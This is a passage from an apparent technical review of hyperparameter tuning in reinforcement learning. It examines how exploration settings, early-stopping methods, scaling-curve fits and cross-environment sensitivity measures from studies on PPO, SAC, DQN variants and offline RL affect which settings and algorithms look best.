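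In *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023) mapped how performance depends on hyperparameters at several points in training. They studied DQN on CartPole, SAC on a hopping robot and PPO on a two-legged walker, with 128 settings and five seeds for each. They divided training into three or four phases. In each phase, they trained all 128 settings from the same starting policy, recorded the returns at the end of the phase, and then continued every run to the end of training. The setting with the best final performance supplied the starting policy for the next phase.

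The maps changed a lot from phase to phase. For PPO, a single region of good settings moved during training. For SAC, the good range of discount factors stayed about the same, while more and more learning rates gave close to the best performance.

This is only indirect evidence about exploration. Mohan and colleagues varied the final value of epsilon for DQN from 0.01 to 1, but the maps they discuss show the learning rate and the discount factor. Every phase after the first also starts from a policy already trained with a good setting, so the later maps show which setting to switch to next rather than which to keep throughout training. A fixed value that is mediocre in every phase could still outperform one that is excellent in the first phase and terrible in the last.

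Mohan and colleagues also checked whether repeated runs of one setting gave similar returns or split into separate groups. In the last phase, the returns split into groups for 61% of the SAC settings and 80% of the PPO settings. The average curve for these settings could easily look unlike any actual run. They suspect that tuning methods based on partial training curves may not be well suited to reinforcement learning, though they didn't test any.

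The amount of exploration also changes during training. *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) used a bandit algorithm to choose how often and for how long agents switched into an exploring mode on seven Atari games. The share of exploratory steps changed between the first and last 10% of training, in different ways in different games, and high scores commonly required a share far below half.

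Agents that spend the same share of their steps exploring can still have different training curves. On Frostbite and Gravitar, Pîslar and colleagues compared agents that all spent 10% of their steps exploring. Agents that started exploring when their recent predictions of reward had been wrong scored higher than agents that explored at regular intervals.

### Methods that score or stop unfinished runs

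Hyperband, a widely used tuning method, trains many random settings briefly, drops the worst, and trains the rest for longer. It works only if early rankings resemble final ones. In the worked example, dropping settings by current score at any point before 5.3 million steps removes strong exploration.

*PriorBand* (2023) counts a tuning problem as well suited to early stopping if the rank correlation between scores at 10% of the budget and final scores is at least 0.8, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. In the worked example, with a budget of 8 million steps, the correlation is −1. An experimenter can calculate the correlation only after running some settings to the end, so this check is most helpful when many similar environments still need tuning.

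Another early-stopping method, Freeze-thaw, assumes that training error falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Such a curve has no inflection point, so the method cannot predict a late rise in returns. Nguyen, Schulze and Osborne (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Iterative Learning*, point out that returns in reinforcement learning also fluctuate widely, so Freeze-thaw would stop even good runs whenever their returns dipped.

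Their own method, BOIL, uses the logistic function as a set of weights. It turns a whole training curve into a single score:

$$y = \sum_{u=1}^{t} \frac{r(u)}{1 + e^{-g_0(u - m_0)}}$$

Here $r(u)$ is the return in episode $u$, $m_0$ is the point where the weight reaches one half, and $g_0$ sets how sharply the weight rises. Early returns get little weight, and a setting scores well if it reaches a high return and stays there. A statistical model predicts the score for untried settings and run lengths, and BOIL picks the next run by weighing the expected improvement against the computing time. BOIL learns $m_0$ and $g_0$ from the data by looking for values that make the scores easy to model.

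The point in training where the weights increase can determine which exploration setting scores higher. In the worked example with 8 million steps, if the weight switches sharply from 0 to 1 at 3 million steps, weak exploration has an average return of 59, compared with 54 for strong exploration. If the switch happens at 4 million steps, strong exploration scores higher, with 66 compared with 60. Weights that make scores easy to model don't necessarily reflect what the experimenter wants from the agent.

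Nguyen and colleagues tested BOIL on three simple control tasks and averaged the results over 20 repeats. BOIL found good settings in less computing time than Hyperband and the other methods they compared. But they measured success with the weighted score that BOIL maximises, and they tuned only learning rates and the discount factor, leaving the entropy coefficient and the epsilon schedule fixed. On one task, a logarithmic weight and a plain average worked about as well as the logistic weight, so the S-shape doesn't seem essential. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) describes the choice of a sigmoid as motivated mainly by intuitive arguments.

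An experimenter can also save compute by tuning on an easier task or a smaller model instead of shortening the runs. For simulated characters that learn to walk, *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for Physics-based Character Animation* (2021) reports that some good body designs looked worse early in training. Its tuning method uses easier versions of the task, which preserved the ranking of settings well. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters in place of one with 7 billion. The rankings of five settings on the two models differed only by one swapped pair of neighbours, a rank correlation of 0.90. A match at least this close would occur by chance about one time in 24. The main failures were high learning rates that did well on the small model but could make the large one overfit.

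Easier tasks are a risky substitute for tuning a parameter that controls exploration. According to the detour formula, an epsilon-greedy agent with 100 known moves and five new ones does best with epsilon at about 0.095. If the easier version needs only two new moves, the best value falls to about 0.039, less than half the right value for the real task.

### Sigmoid fits to language-model training

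Curve fitting has worked best in long training runs for language models. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which training methods keep improving with more compute. They modelled the pass rate on held-out maths problems as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the amount of compute and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the point where the model has made half of its total gain. This is the same logistic curve as before, with $\ln C$ in place of time and $B$ in place of $k$.

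The change of axis moves the inflection point. With $B = 1.70$, the value they fitted to their longest run, the inflection point is at $C_{\text{mid}}$ on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis it is at 45% of $C_{\text{mid}}$, after 21% of the gain, and if $B$ were 1 or less, the curve would have no inflection point on that axis. Inflection points can therefore be compared only if they are all measured on the same type of axis.

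Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid with a grid search over $A$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the reward rose quickly and didn't follow the curve. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the sigmoid fitted to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a plateau of 0.645, while a power law fitted to the same data predicted 1.0. When they extended the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate followed the sigmoid closely and levelled off near 0.65. Three repeats of a shorter run gave plateaus within 0.015 of each other, and Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error.

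Their experiments also include settings that started slowly and later overtook others. Raising the limit on the length of the model's answers from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher plateau, and larger batches had the same effect. Khatri and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its plateau first and its speed second.

These fits used about half of the final compute, far more than the 10% that failed on Atari. The training methods they worked for were also already stable, whereas the researchers' starting method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. None of the main comparisons swept an exploration parameter.

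Other studies suggest caution about extending the fits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and found that how well the curves predicted later performance depended on the training data and the kind of test problem. A straight line has no plateau, so the two curves must eventually separate even if both fit the early data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also uses a straight line, and treats it as an approximation that holds only over the measured range.

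Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted curves for performance and for the best hyperparameters as compute increased. In Craftax, the fits were accurate, but the best performance for a given amount of compute didn't follow one simple law throughout training. The paper argues against expecting such laws in arbitrary environments. A curve that predicts well in one game may therefore fail in another, which is a serious problem for anyone setting exploration separately in each.

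### An illustrative procedure

The following example shows how an experimenter might use training curves to choose a value without dropping those that lead to slow learning at first. The numbers are only illustrative.

1. Choose widely spaced values, such as bonus coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and train five seeds of each for half the planned number of steps.
2. Test every run regularly with exploratory moves switched off, and note whether its return has taken off and when.
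3. Drop a value if its runs have levelled off clearly below those of another value. Keep any value whose runs are still rising, even if their returns are low.
4. Look more closely at runs that are still flat. If the agent has never found a reward, it may need more exploration or just more time. If it often finds the goal but doesn't learn to return to it, it is probably exploring too much.
5. Train the remaining values to full length, then repeat the best two at full length with new seeds.

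In the worked example, an experimenter who checks at 4 million steps keeps strong exploration, because its return is 11 and rising by about 19 points per million steps. At 2 million steps, the return is only 0.2, with no visible rise. The experimenter doesn't know in advance which situation applies, so checking at the halfway point is also a guess.

Dropping values early saves a modest amount of training. With a full length of 8 million steps, training five values with five seeds each takes 200 million steps. If the experimenter drops two values halfway, the search takes 160 million. Repeating the best two values with ten new seeds adds another 160 million either way, so the total falls from 360 million to 320 million, or by 11%. Dropping values sooner would save more steps but would also eliminate more values that start slowly and do well later.

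No published study appears to have validated inflection points as a general way to choose exploration parameters, so the procedure is a heuristic. The closest methods, such as Schaul and colleagues' bandit, use the rate of learning to adjust exploration during a run. *Guided Policy Exploration for Markov Decision Processes using an Uncertainty-Based Value-of-Information Criterion* (2018) bases the adjustment on the policy's cross-entropy, which reflects how quickly the agent is learning about its environment. Neither method uses an inflection point to set a fixed value.

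Researchers could test the heuristic without new training if they already have complete curves from a sweep in 20 or more environments. They could apply it to the first 10%, 25% or 50% of training in half of the seeds, then use the full curves from the other half to measure how much lower the chosen value's return is than the best value's. The heuristic would have to beat three simpler choices that use the same number of steps: the value with the highest current return, the value with the steepest current slope, and one value for every environment.

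The researchers would need to fix the smoothing window and the definition of a take-off before looking at the final returns, because both are easy to adjust until the rule looks good. The test should also include environments where strong exploration never improves returns. If it used only games that are hard to explore, a rule that simply favoured curves that rise late would do well, but it would then choose far too much exploration in games like Pong.

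## Large studies of how much tuning for each environment matters

A few research groups have run searches much larger than a sweep of one parameter, varying several hyperparameters at once. A sweep of one parameter usually has too few runs to measure how much reward an agent loses by using the same setting in every environment, and it can't show whether tuning another hyperparameter would have helped more.

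### Measuring what a shared setting loses

Returns in different environments have to be on a common scale before anyone can average them. Good settings earn returns of more than 2,000 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and about 30 to 40 in Swimmer. Adkins and colleagues therefore rescale the results in each environment. They take the average return over the whole of training for every algorithm and setting they tried there, and find the 5th and 95th percentiles, $p_5$ and $p_{95}$. If algorithm $\omega$ with setting $h$ has an average return of $R$ in environment $e$, its normalised score is

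$$\Gamma(\omega,e,h) = \frac{R - p_5}{p_{95} - p_5}$$

For example, if the percentiles are 200 and 2,200, an average return of 1,700 becomes a score of 0.75. The best settings score slightly above 1.

For a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$, hyperparameter sensitivity is then

$$\Phi(\omega) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(\omega,e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(\omega,e,h)$$

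The left-hand term is the per-environment tuned score, which is the average score when each environment uses its own best setting. The right-hand term is the cross-environment tuned score, which is the highest average score that any single setting achieves across all environments.

Suppose an algorithm has three settings and two environments:

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
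|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

With separate tuning, the experimenter uses A in environment 1 and C in environment 2, for an average of 0.9. The best shared setting is B, which averages 0.6, so the sensitivity is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. An experimenter who considered only the best setting from each environment would miss B, because it isn't the best in either.

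### 4.3 million runs of PPO

Adkins and colleagues used the metric to test the common belief that normalising PPO's inputs or learning signals makes it easier to tune. They compared plain PPO with six versions that each added one kind of normalisation. Three of these rescaled the advantages that PPO learns from. Supporters expect rescaling to make one entropy coefficient work in more environments, because it removes the effect of reward size.

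They varied four hyperparameters:

- the entropy coefficient, from 0.001 to 10 in tenfold steps
- the step size of the policy network
- the step size of the value network, also called the critic
- $\lambda$, which sets how far the agent relies on the rewards it actually received and how far on its own estimates of future reward

The study tested five values of each of four hyperparameters, for a total of 625 settings. It ran each setting 200 times for each of seven versions of PPO in each of five simulated robot tasks from the Brax library (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d), which comes to 4.375 million runs of 3 million steps each. Repeating each setting so many times left lucky seeds with little influence. In HalfCheetah, plain PPO's best setting had an average return of 2,312 and a standard deviation of 172 across runs, so the standard error of the average is about 12.

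No version both raised the score achieved with tuning for each environment and lowered hyperparameter sensitivity. All three forms of advantage normalisation raised this score, but they also raised sensitivity.

The sizes of these two increases determine what happens to an experimenter who uses one setting everywhere. By definition, the cross-environment tuned score is the per-environment tuned score minus the sensitivity. If sensitivity rises by more than the tuned score, the best shared setting must be getting worse. This gives the last column of the table:

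| Change to PPO | Per-environment tuned score | Sensitivity | Score of the best shared setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise advantages within each small batch | Higher | Higher, by less | Higher |
| Divide advantages by a percentile range (two forms) | Higher | Higher, by more | Lower |
| Compress the value network's targets with a logarithm | Lower | Perhaps slightly higher | Lower |
| Normalise observations (two forms) | Little change | Perhaps slightly lower | Little change |

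A research group that tuned PPO separately in each task would therefore be right to conclude that percentile scaling helps, and a group that used one setting for all five would be right to conclude that it hurts. The directions of the effects come from the plotted averages, and some confidence intervals are wide, especially for observation normalisation.

### Which hyperparameters were worth tuning

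Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a single hyperparameter tuned for each environment and the other needs a dozen. Adkins and colleagues distinguish them with a measure they call effective hyperparameter dimensionality. Start from the best shared setting, $h^*$, and choose a set $S$ of hyperparameters to tune separately in each environment, leaving the rest at their values in $h^*$. The effective dimensionality is the size of the smallest $S$ for which

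$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\;\max_{h:\,h_i=h^*_i\text{ for }i\notin S}\Gamma(\omega,e,h)\;\ge\;0.95\times\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\max_h\Gamma(\omega,e,h)$$

Suppose the best shared setting scores 0.60 and tuning all four hyperparameters for each environment scores 0.90. The target is 95% of 0.90, or 0.855. If tuning the best single hyperparameter raises the score to 0.78 and tuning the best pair raises it to 0.87, the effective dimensionality is 2.

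The appendix lists the best subsets of hyperparameters to tune in each task, by subset size. For plain PPO, the best single hyperparameter to tune was $\lambda$. The best pair was $\lambda$ and the entropy coefficient, and the best three added the value network's step size. Tuning the entropy coefficient, which controls exploration, was therefore worthwhile, but less valuable than tuning $\lambda$.

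With percentile scaling, the value network's step size became the most useful hyperparameter to tune for each environment, followed by $\lambda$ and the policy's step size. The entropy coefficient was the best one to leave at a shared value, as supporters of advantage normalisation would expect. Overall sensitivity still rose because the step sizes needed more tuning.

The best entropy coefficients in each task fit this account fairly well:

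| Task | Return with plain PPO | Plain PPO | Standardised advantages | Percentile scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 39 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,312 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Hopper | 1,003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Swimmer | 33 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Walker2d | 761 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For plain PPO the best values differ by a factor of 100, and with either kind of normalisation they differ by a factor of 10. But the size of the rewards can't be the whole explanation for plain PPO. Its return in HalfCheetah is about 60 times its return in Ant, yet the best coefficient is the same, while Hopper and Walker2d have similar returns and best coefficients 100 times apart. (Total return is only a rough guide to the size of the advantages, so this comparison is suggestive at most.)

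Each coefficient also comes from the best combination of all four hyperparameters, and another combination with a different coefficient may have scored almost as well. For plain PPO, the best coefficient on Hopper and Swimmer was the lowest one tested, and the search didn't include zero, so these tasks might need an even lower entropy coefficient or none. Scoring agents by average return during training favours such low values. Adkins and colleagues also plot results for final return, but they found it noisy because some runs collapse late in training.

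### How the environments and the grid change the answer

Sensitivity depends on the environments and candidate settings as well as the algorithm, as Adkins and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that anyone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy environments. If the example with settings A, B and C gets a third environment in which all three score 0.9, the per-environment tuned score stays at 0.9, but B's average rises to 0.7 and the sensitivity falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Percentile normalisation makes this manipulation harder because it stretches even small differences between settings across most of the scale.

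The measured sensitivity also depends on which settings are tried. If the experimenter had never tried B, the best shared setting would be C, with 0.55, and the sensitivity would be 0.35. A coarse grid can leave out good compromises and so exaggerate the need for separate tuning. To check how much the choice of environments mattered, Adkins and colleagues dropped each of the five tasks in turn. The numbers shifted, but the versions of PPO mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO.

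A weak algorithm can also have low sensitivity simply because its scores are low even when tuned. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* and divide the sensitivity by the per-environment tuned score. Halving every score in the example would halve the sensitivity to 0.15, but the shared setting would still score a third lower than separate tuning.

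The study applied the relative measure to SAC, six variants of it and two other algorithms on 14 tasks, with about 27,000 runs in total. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, the best shared setting lost 37.9% of the tuned score for PPO, 17.5% for SAC and 13.8% for the best variant of SAC. On the seven tasks with discrete actions, SAC and the variants that performed about as well lost roughly 20–30%.

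The gap between PPO and SAC is probably somewhat inflated, because Kleuker and colleagues centred their search on a configuration they had tuned for SAC. Their budget also works out at roughly 230 runs to average per algorithm and task, compared with 125,000 in the PPO study, so more of their measured sensitivity may come from lucky runs.

Kleuker and colleagues also tested settings on environments that were not used to tune them. For each task $m$, they chose the setting with the best average score on all the other tasks and recorded its score on $m$. PPO lost more than half of its tuned score on the continuous tasks, and the best SAC variant lost about a quarter.

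This loss is never smaller than the sensitivity. The setting chosen without task $m$ does at least as well on the other tasks as the best shared setting, but the best shared setting does at least as well on all tasks together, so it must do at least as well on $m$. In the example with A, B and C, an experimenter who tuned only in environment 1 would choose A and score 0.1 in environment 2, and one who tuned only in environment 2 would choose C and score 0.2 in environment 1. The average is 0.15, a loss of 0.75 from the tuned score of 0.9, even though the sensitivity is only 0.3. Sensitivity is therefore an optimistic estimate of the loss for someone who takes a published setting to a new environment.

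### How many settings to try

An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data never chooses what to try during training, so it has no exploration parameter. Studies of such agents can still show how widely good settings vary between environments. The largest, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, used nearly a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, half from continuous control and half from Atari. It tried 200 different settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. A score of 0 means the policy did as well as random actions, and 1 means it matched the average return in the recorded data.

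Tuning reversed the ranking of two algorithms, BCQ and IQL. BCQ scored higher on 49 shared datasets with the settings from the original papers, or the closest available, but IQL was ahead after the search.

The researchers then compared how much scores varied between settings and between seeds. Settings produced more variation in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Some of this comes from very poor settings that no one would keep, but the figure was still 83% after the researchers removed outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Extra seeds therefore help little when an experimenter has tried only a handful of settings, but they become important when the experimenter is choosing between several good ones.

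On continuous control, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the algorithms' ranking took longer to match the one from the full search. An experimenter could stop at 50 trials with a good setting for every algorithm and still be wrong about which algorithm is best. On Atari, the ranking was close to its final order after 10 to 25 trials, while the scores continued to rise.

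For most algorithms, one to three hyperparameters accounted for most of the effect. ReBRAC, for example, had nine, and the three most important in each environment accounted for a median of 86% of the total effect, compared with 33% if all nine had mattered equally. For ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate was the most important overall, but on several datasets the number of actions it carried out before predicting again mattered more.

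The researchers measured a hyperparameter's importance by the absolute rank correlation between its value and the score. This works if the score steadily rises or falls as the value increases. If the score peaks in the middle of the range and falls off evenly on both sides, the correlation is zero, however much the hyperparameter matters. This weakness would be serious for exploration parameters, which often show such a peak because too little and too much exploration both lower the return. Other hyperparameters can behave similarly. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) reports pronounced U-shaped curves for the effects of the learning rate and the discount factor in HalfCheetah.

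### What a default built from other environments recovers

A full search in every environment takes too much compute for many projects, so the JumpStart researchers tested a simple way to build a single, better default configuration for each algorithm. They pooled the best 10% of trials from each training environment. They then took the median of each numerical hyperparameter, using a logarithmic scale where that suited the range, and the most common choice for each categorical one.

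They tested it with six algorithms on 25 environments that had played no part in building it. Their summary score was the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results:

| Configuration | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|
| Defaults of a widely used software library | 0.47 |
| Median of good settings from other environments | 0.70 |
| Full tuning in each environment | 0.93 |

The new defaults closed half of the gap between the library's defaults and full tuning, without any trials in the target environment. Much of the apparent need for separate tuning therefore came from poor defaults. The new defaults still scored about 25% below full tuning.

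To find out why the medians worked, the researchers looked at the values used by the best quarter of trials in each environment and marked out the region containing 80% of them. Depending on the algorithm, the medians fell inside this region for about 61% to 83% of hyperparameters and environments. The library's defaults did so for 33% to 63%, and values drawn at random from the search range for 52% to 63%, so the defaults did about as well as random values or worse. Good values in different environments evidently overlap a great deal. However, the researchers checked each hyperparameter separately, and values that are good individually can still work badly together.

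The same method might work less well for an exploration parameter. An environment with a long detour and one with a narrow path can need ranges of epsilon that don't overlap, and the median of the good values may fall between the two ranges and suit neither environment.

### From one game or training budget to another

In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) studied agents that collect their own data. They trained two relatives of DQN, DER and DrQ(ε), on 26 Atari games, changing one hyperparameter at a time. They used two training budgets for each game, 400,000 frames and 40 million frames, and five seeds per hyperparameter value, for a total of about 108,000 runs.

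They wanted to know whether the values of a hyperparameter $H$ keep the same order from best to worst when something else changes. For each value $h$, they take its highest and lowest rank, $r_{\max}(h)$ and $r_{\min}(h)$, across the conditions they compare. Values whose results overlap get averaged ranks. They call the average spread the THC score, short for Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency:

$$\text{THC}(H) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \frac{r_{\max}(h) - r_{\min}(h)}{|H|-1}$$

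A score of 0 means the values rank the same in every condition, and a score near 1 means most values are among the best in one condition and among the worst in another.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues found scores below 0.5 when they compared the two agents, and the highest scores when they compared games. They conclude that good settings mostly carry over between agents but not between games. However, the formula favours this result, because the gap between the highest and lowest rank can't shrink as conditions are added. If five values were ranked at random, the expected score would be 0.4 for two conditions and almost 1 for 26. A score below 0.5 for two agents is therefore weak evidence that settings carry over between them, and a high score for 26 games is weak evidence that settings don't carry over between games. Averaging the ranks of overlapping results reduces this problem but doesn't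 remove it.

The results for individual games are more convincing:

- For DrQ(ε) with the long budget, a batch size of 4 was best in Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest and the worst value in nearly all the other games.
- For DER, a discount factor of 0.99 was best in 12 games, including Breakout and Seaquest, but the worst value in Private Eye.
- In Gopher, DER's return rose about 28-fold when the researchers reduced the update horizon from 10 to 1. The update horizon is the number of steps of real reward the agent adds up before relying on its own estimate of the rest.

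Gopher is an extreme case that the researchers chose to examine closely, so its 28-fold gain isn't typical. But the gain is too large to plausibly come from seed noise.

The best settings also changed with the training budget. With the short budget, DER did best when it updated its network after every step and badly when it updated after every sixth step. With 100 times as much data, updating after every sixth step was much better. So a change in budget can require retuning even if the game and the agent stay the same.

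Obando-Ceron and colleagues included epsilon in their search, with values from 0 to 0.1, but they don't describe how its best value changed between games. The closest evidence on exploration and training budgets comes from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, where a preliminary search with small amounts of compute showed that the best entropy coefficient stayed the same as the budget changed. The researchers then fixed it at 0.01 in Starpilot, a shooting game, and 0.001 in Craftax. The best batch size grew with compute, and their fitted formulas imply that 100 times as much compute calls for a batch about six times as large in Starpilot and just over three times as large in Craftax. In these two games, the entropy coefficient depended more on the environment than on the budget, though the researchers give no scores for the other coefficients they tried.

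### Changes within one environment

Even a single environment can have many versions. *Hyperparameters in Contextual RL are Highly Situational* (Eimer, Benjamins and Lindauer, 2022) varied the strength of gravity in Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole and balances it, and the length of one link in Acrobot, a two-link arm. The agent could observe the changed quantity in half of the experiments.

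They tuned each case with PB2, a method that trains several agents in parallel and adjusts their hyperparameters as they learn. They then tested the schedules it had found with five new seeds. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better:

| Environment | Agent can't observe the change | Agent can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −312 | −262 |
| Acrobot (best seed) | −185 | −80 |

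The extra information helped, but it also made tuning less reliable. In Acrobot, most seeds failed when the agent could observe the link's length, even with schedules that worked well for other seeds. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft under varying gravity, PB2's schedules improved performance only when the agent couldn't observe gravity, and even then the agent didn't solve the task.

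Eimer and colleagues conclude that the right hyperparameters depend on what the agent can observe, as well as on the task. Their evidence is weak because they ran each search with only one seed, so two searches could easily have ended with different schedules by chance. They call the results preliminary. In Acrobot and LunarLander, they tuned PPO's entropy coefficient along with five other hyperparameters, so the results can't show what exploration contributed.

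They also trained each agent on all the versions together. This doesn't show whether strong gravity needs different settings from weak gravity, which they mention only as one of several possible reasons for the failure in LunarLander. If it does, an experimenter who tunes once for Pendulum is already using a compromise, like setting B in the worked example.

### What each choice of environments hides

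Every study that compared settings across environments found that the best one changes, but they measured different things:

| Study | Environments | Exploration parameter | Loss without tuning in the target environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adkins and colleagues | 5 simulated robots | Entropy coefficient, with three other hyperparameters | Larger with advantage normalisation than without |
| Kleuker and colleagues | 7 tasks with continuous actions | Not measured separately | More than half for PPO, about a quarter for the best variant of SAC |
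| JumpStart | 25 held-out environments with recorded data | None | About a quarter |
| Obando-Ceron and colleagues | 26 Atari games | Epsilon, with no results described for each game | Up to 28-fold for one hyperparameter in one game |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies define the tuned score differently and search different ranges. Still, they suggest that the loss depends heavily on the algorithm.

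The studies also partly agree about which hyperparameters need separate values for each environment. Several of the most important ones control how much the agent relies on distant rewards: $\lambda$ for plain PPO, the update horizon and discount factor for DER, and the discount factor for BCQ on continuous control. Tuning exploration parameters leaves less of the tuning budget for these. In the one study that ranked an entropy coefficient against other hyperparameters, it never ranked higher than second.

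That ranking might be different in harder environments. In all five Brax tasks, the agent moves a simulated body and gets feedback on its movement throughout an episode. None of the tasks has a reward at the end of a long detour, where an agent that explored too little would score nothing. Adkins and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find so much sensitivity among such similar tasks, and a set that included Deepsea or Montezuma's Revenge could well show more sensitivity, with a larger share due to exploration. The 26 Atari games don't include Montezuma's Revenge either.

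Like epsilon in CartPole, other hyperparameters can look unimportant in a simple task. In the 2026 SHAP analysis, performance in HalfCheetah changed a lot with the learning rate and discount factor, while performance in InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, stayed stable across most of the range.

Small sets of environments can also change which algorithm wins. The JumpStart researchers drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of their measures in 25% of subsets with 10 datasets and 15% of subsets with 20. By searching through the subsets, they also found, for each of three algorithms, a set of 10 or 12 datasets on which it clearly came first. Every algorithm had already been tuned on every dataset, so thorough tuning doesn't protect a comparison from an unrepresentative choice of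 environments.

None of these studies reports how much return an agent loses when only its exploration parameter has to be the same in every environment. The PPO runs contain the data needed to calculate a version of this. A researcher could start from the best shared setting, keep the other three hyperparameters fixed, choose the best entropy coefficient for each task and calculate how much the average score rises. The increase would be the part of PPO's sensitivity that tuning the entropy coefficient alone can remove.

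## Ways to avoid a separate search in each environment

To avoid a separate search in every environment, an experimenter can share one value across a suite, let the agent adjust the value as it learns, or run the search in a model of the environment. These methods can reduce tuning, but some only replace one environment-specific number with another. For example, an agent that adjusts its own entropy coefficient needs a target entropy. Such a replacement reduces tuning only if the new number can stay the same across environments, or at least affects performance less than the old one.

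### The case for one shared setting

Patterson and colleagues argue that researchers should compare algorithms using one hyperparameter setting across all environments. Tuning separately for each environment shows how well an algorithm can perform after a long search, but not how hard the search was, which someone with a new problem needs to know. With a shared setting, an algorithm that needs different values in different environments scores poorly, so its designers have a reason to make it less sensitive.

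Their benchmark has four steps:

1. Run every candidate setting a few times in every environment, for example with three seeds.
2. Put the returns on a common scale. A result's score is the share of all results in that environment, from every algorithm and setting, that are lower.
3. Average the scores over the environments and keep the single setting with the highest average.
4. Run that setting again in every environment with many more seeds, such as 100, and report those results.

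A return that beats 600 of 800 pooled results scores 0.75, regardless of the margin. *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) renames the benchmark but keeps the same steps.

To show what goes wrong without it, they ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting in six small control tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers that tuned each algorithm separately in each environment. This is how often the simulated papers put the four algorithms in the wrong order:

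| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

They also simulated 10,000 papers that used the benchmark, with three runs per setting for tuning and 250 for the final test. All of them found the right overall order. Such a paper would take 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 for separate tuning with ten runs.

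This comparison favours the benchmark somewhat. A ranking averaged over six environments is easier to get right than a ranking in one, and the benchmark's conclusions about individual environments varied from paper to paper. The 2,208 hours also cover only the ten tuning runs of every setting, not a final test. A researcher who tunes separately could add the same 250 final runs for the same amount of compute.

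A final test can't fix a badly chosen setting, though. Patterson and colleagues measured how much return DQN lost when a small sample led to the wrong choice. With ten seeds or fewer, the loss was several times larger with separate tuning than with the benchmark.

The benchmark also exposed failures that separate tuning had hidden. DeepQ, a version of DQN with a different loss function, looked reliable when it had its own setting in each environment. With one setting for all six, it did worse than random actions in Cliff World and Lunar Lander, because the best overall setting came at the expense of performance in those two.

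Researchers often tune hyperparameters on a few environments and test on the rest. On Atari, for example, they often tune on five of the 57 games. Patterson and colleagues also simulated this approach, with two randomly chosen environments for tuning. The ranking of the algorithms varied widely between simulated papers, even with 100 tuning runs per setting instead of three.

Their experiments provide less evidence about exploration. In the six small tasks, they varied step sizes, memory sizes and similar settings, but not epsilon. Their larger experiment compared two kinds of exploration noise for DDPG on 28 simulated control tasks. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise pushes the robot in similar directions for several steps, while Gaussian noise is independent at each step. With shared settings, the average scores showed no meaningful difference. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did better in 10 of the 28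 tasks, but by a large margin only in one where a two-legged robot has to run. Someone with no time to tune can therefore use either, but the experiment can't show whether separate tuning would favour one in a particular task.

With a shared setting, the best value still depends on the environment, but this dependence counts against the algorithm. That is fair if a better algorithm could avoid it. It is less clearly fair for epsilon, because no value suits both the detour and the narrow path. The best shared epsilon therefore depends on how many environments of each kind are in the suite, and adding a few more detours would raise it. A defender of the benchmark could reply that epsilon-greedy exploration should score lower for this reason, since an agent with a better way of exploring might handle both.

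### Agents built to run on one configuration

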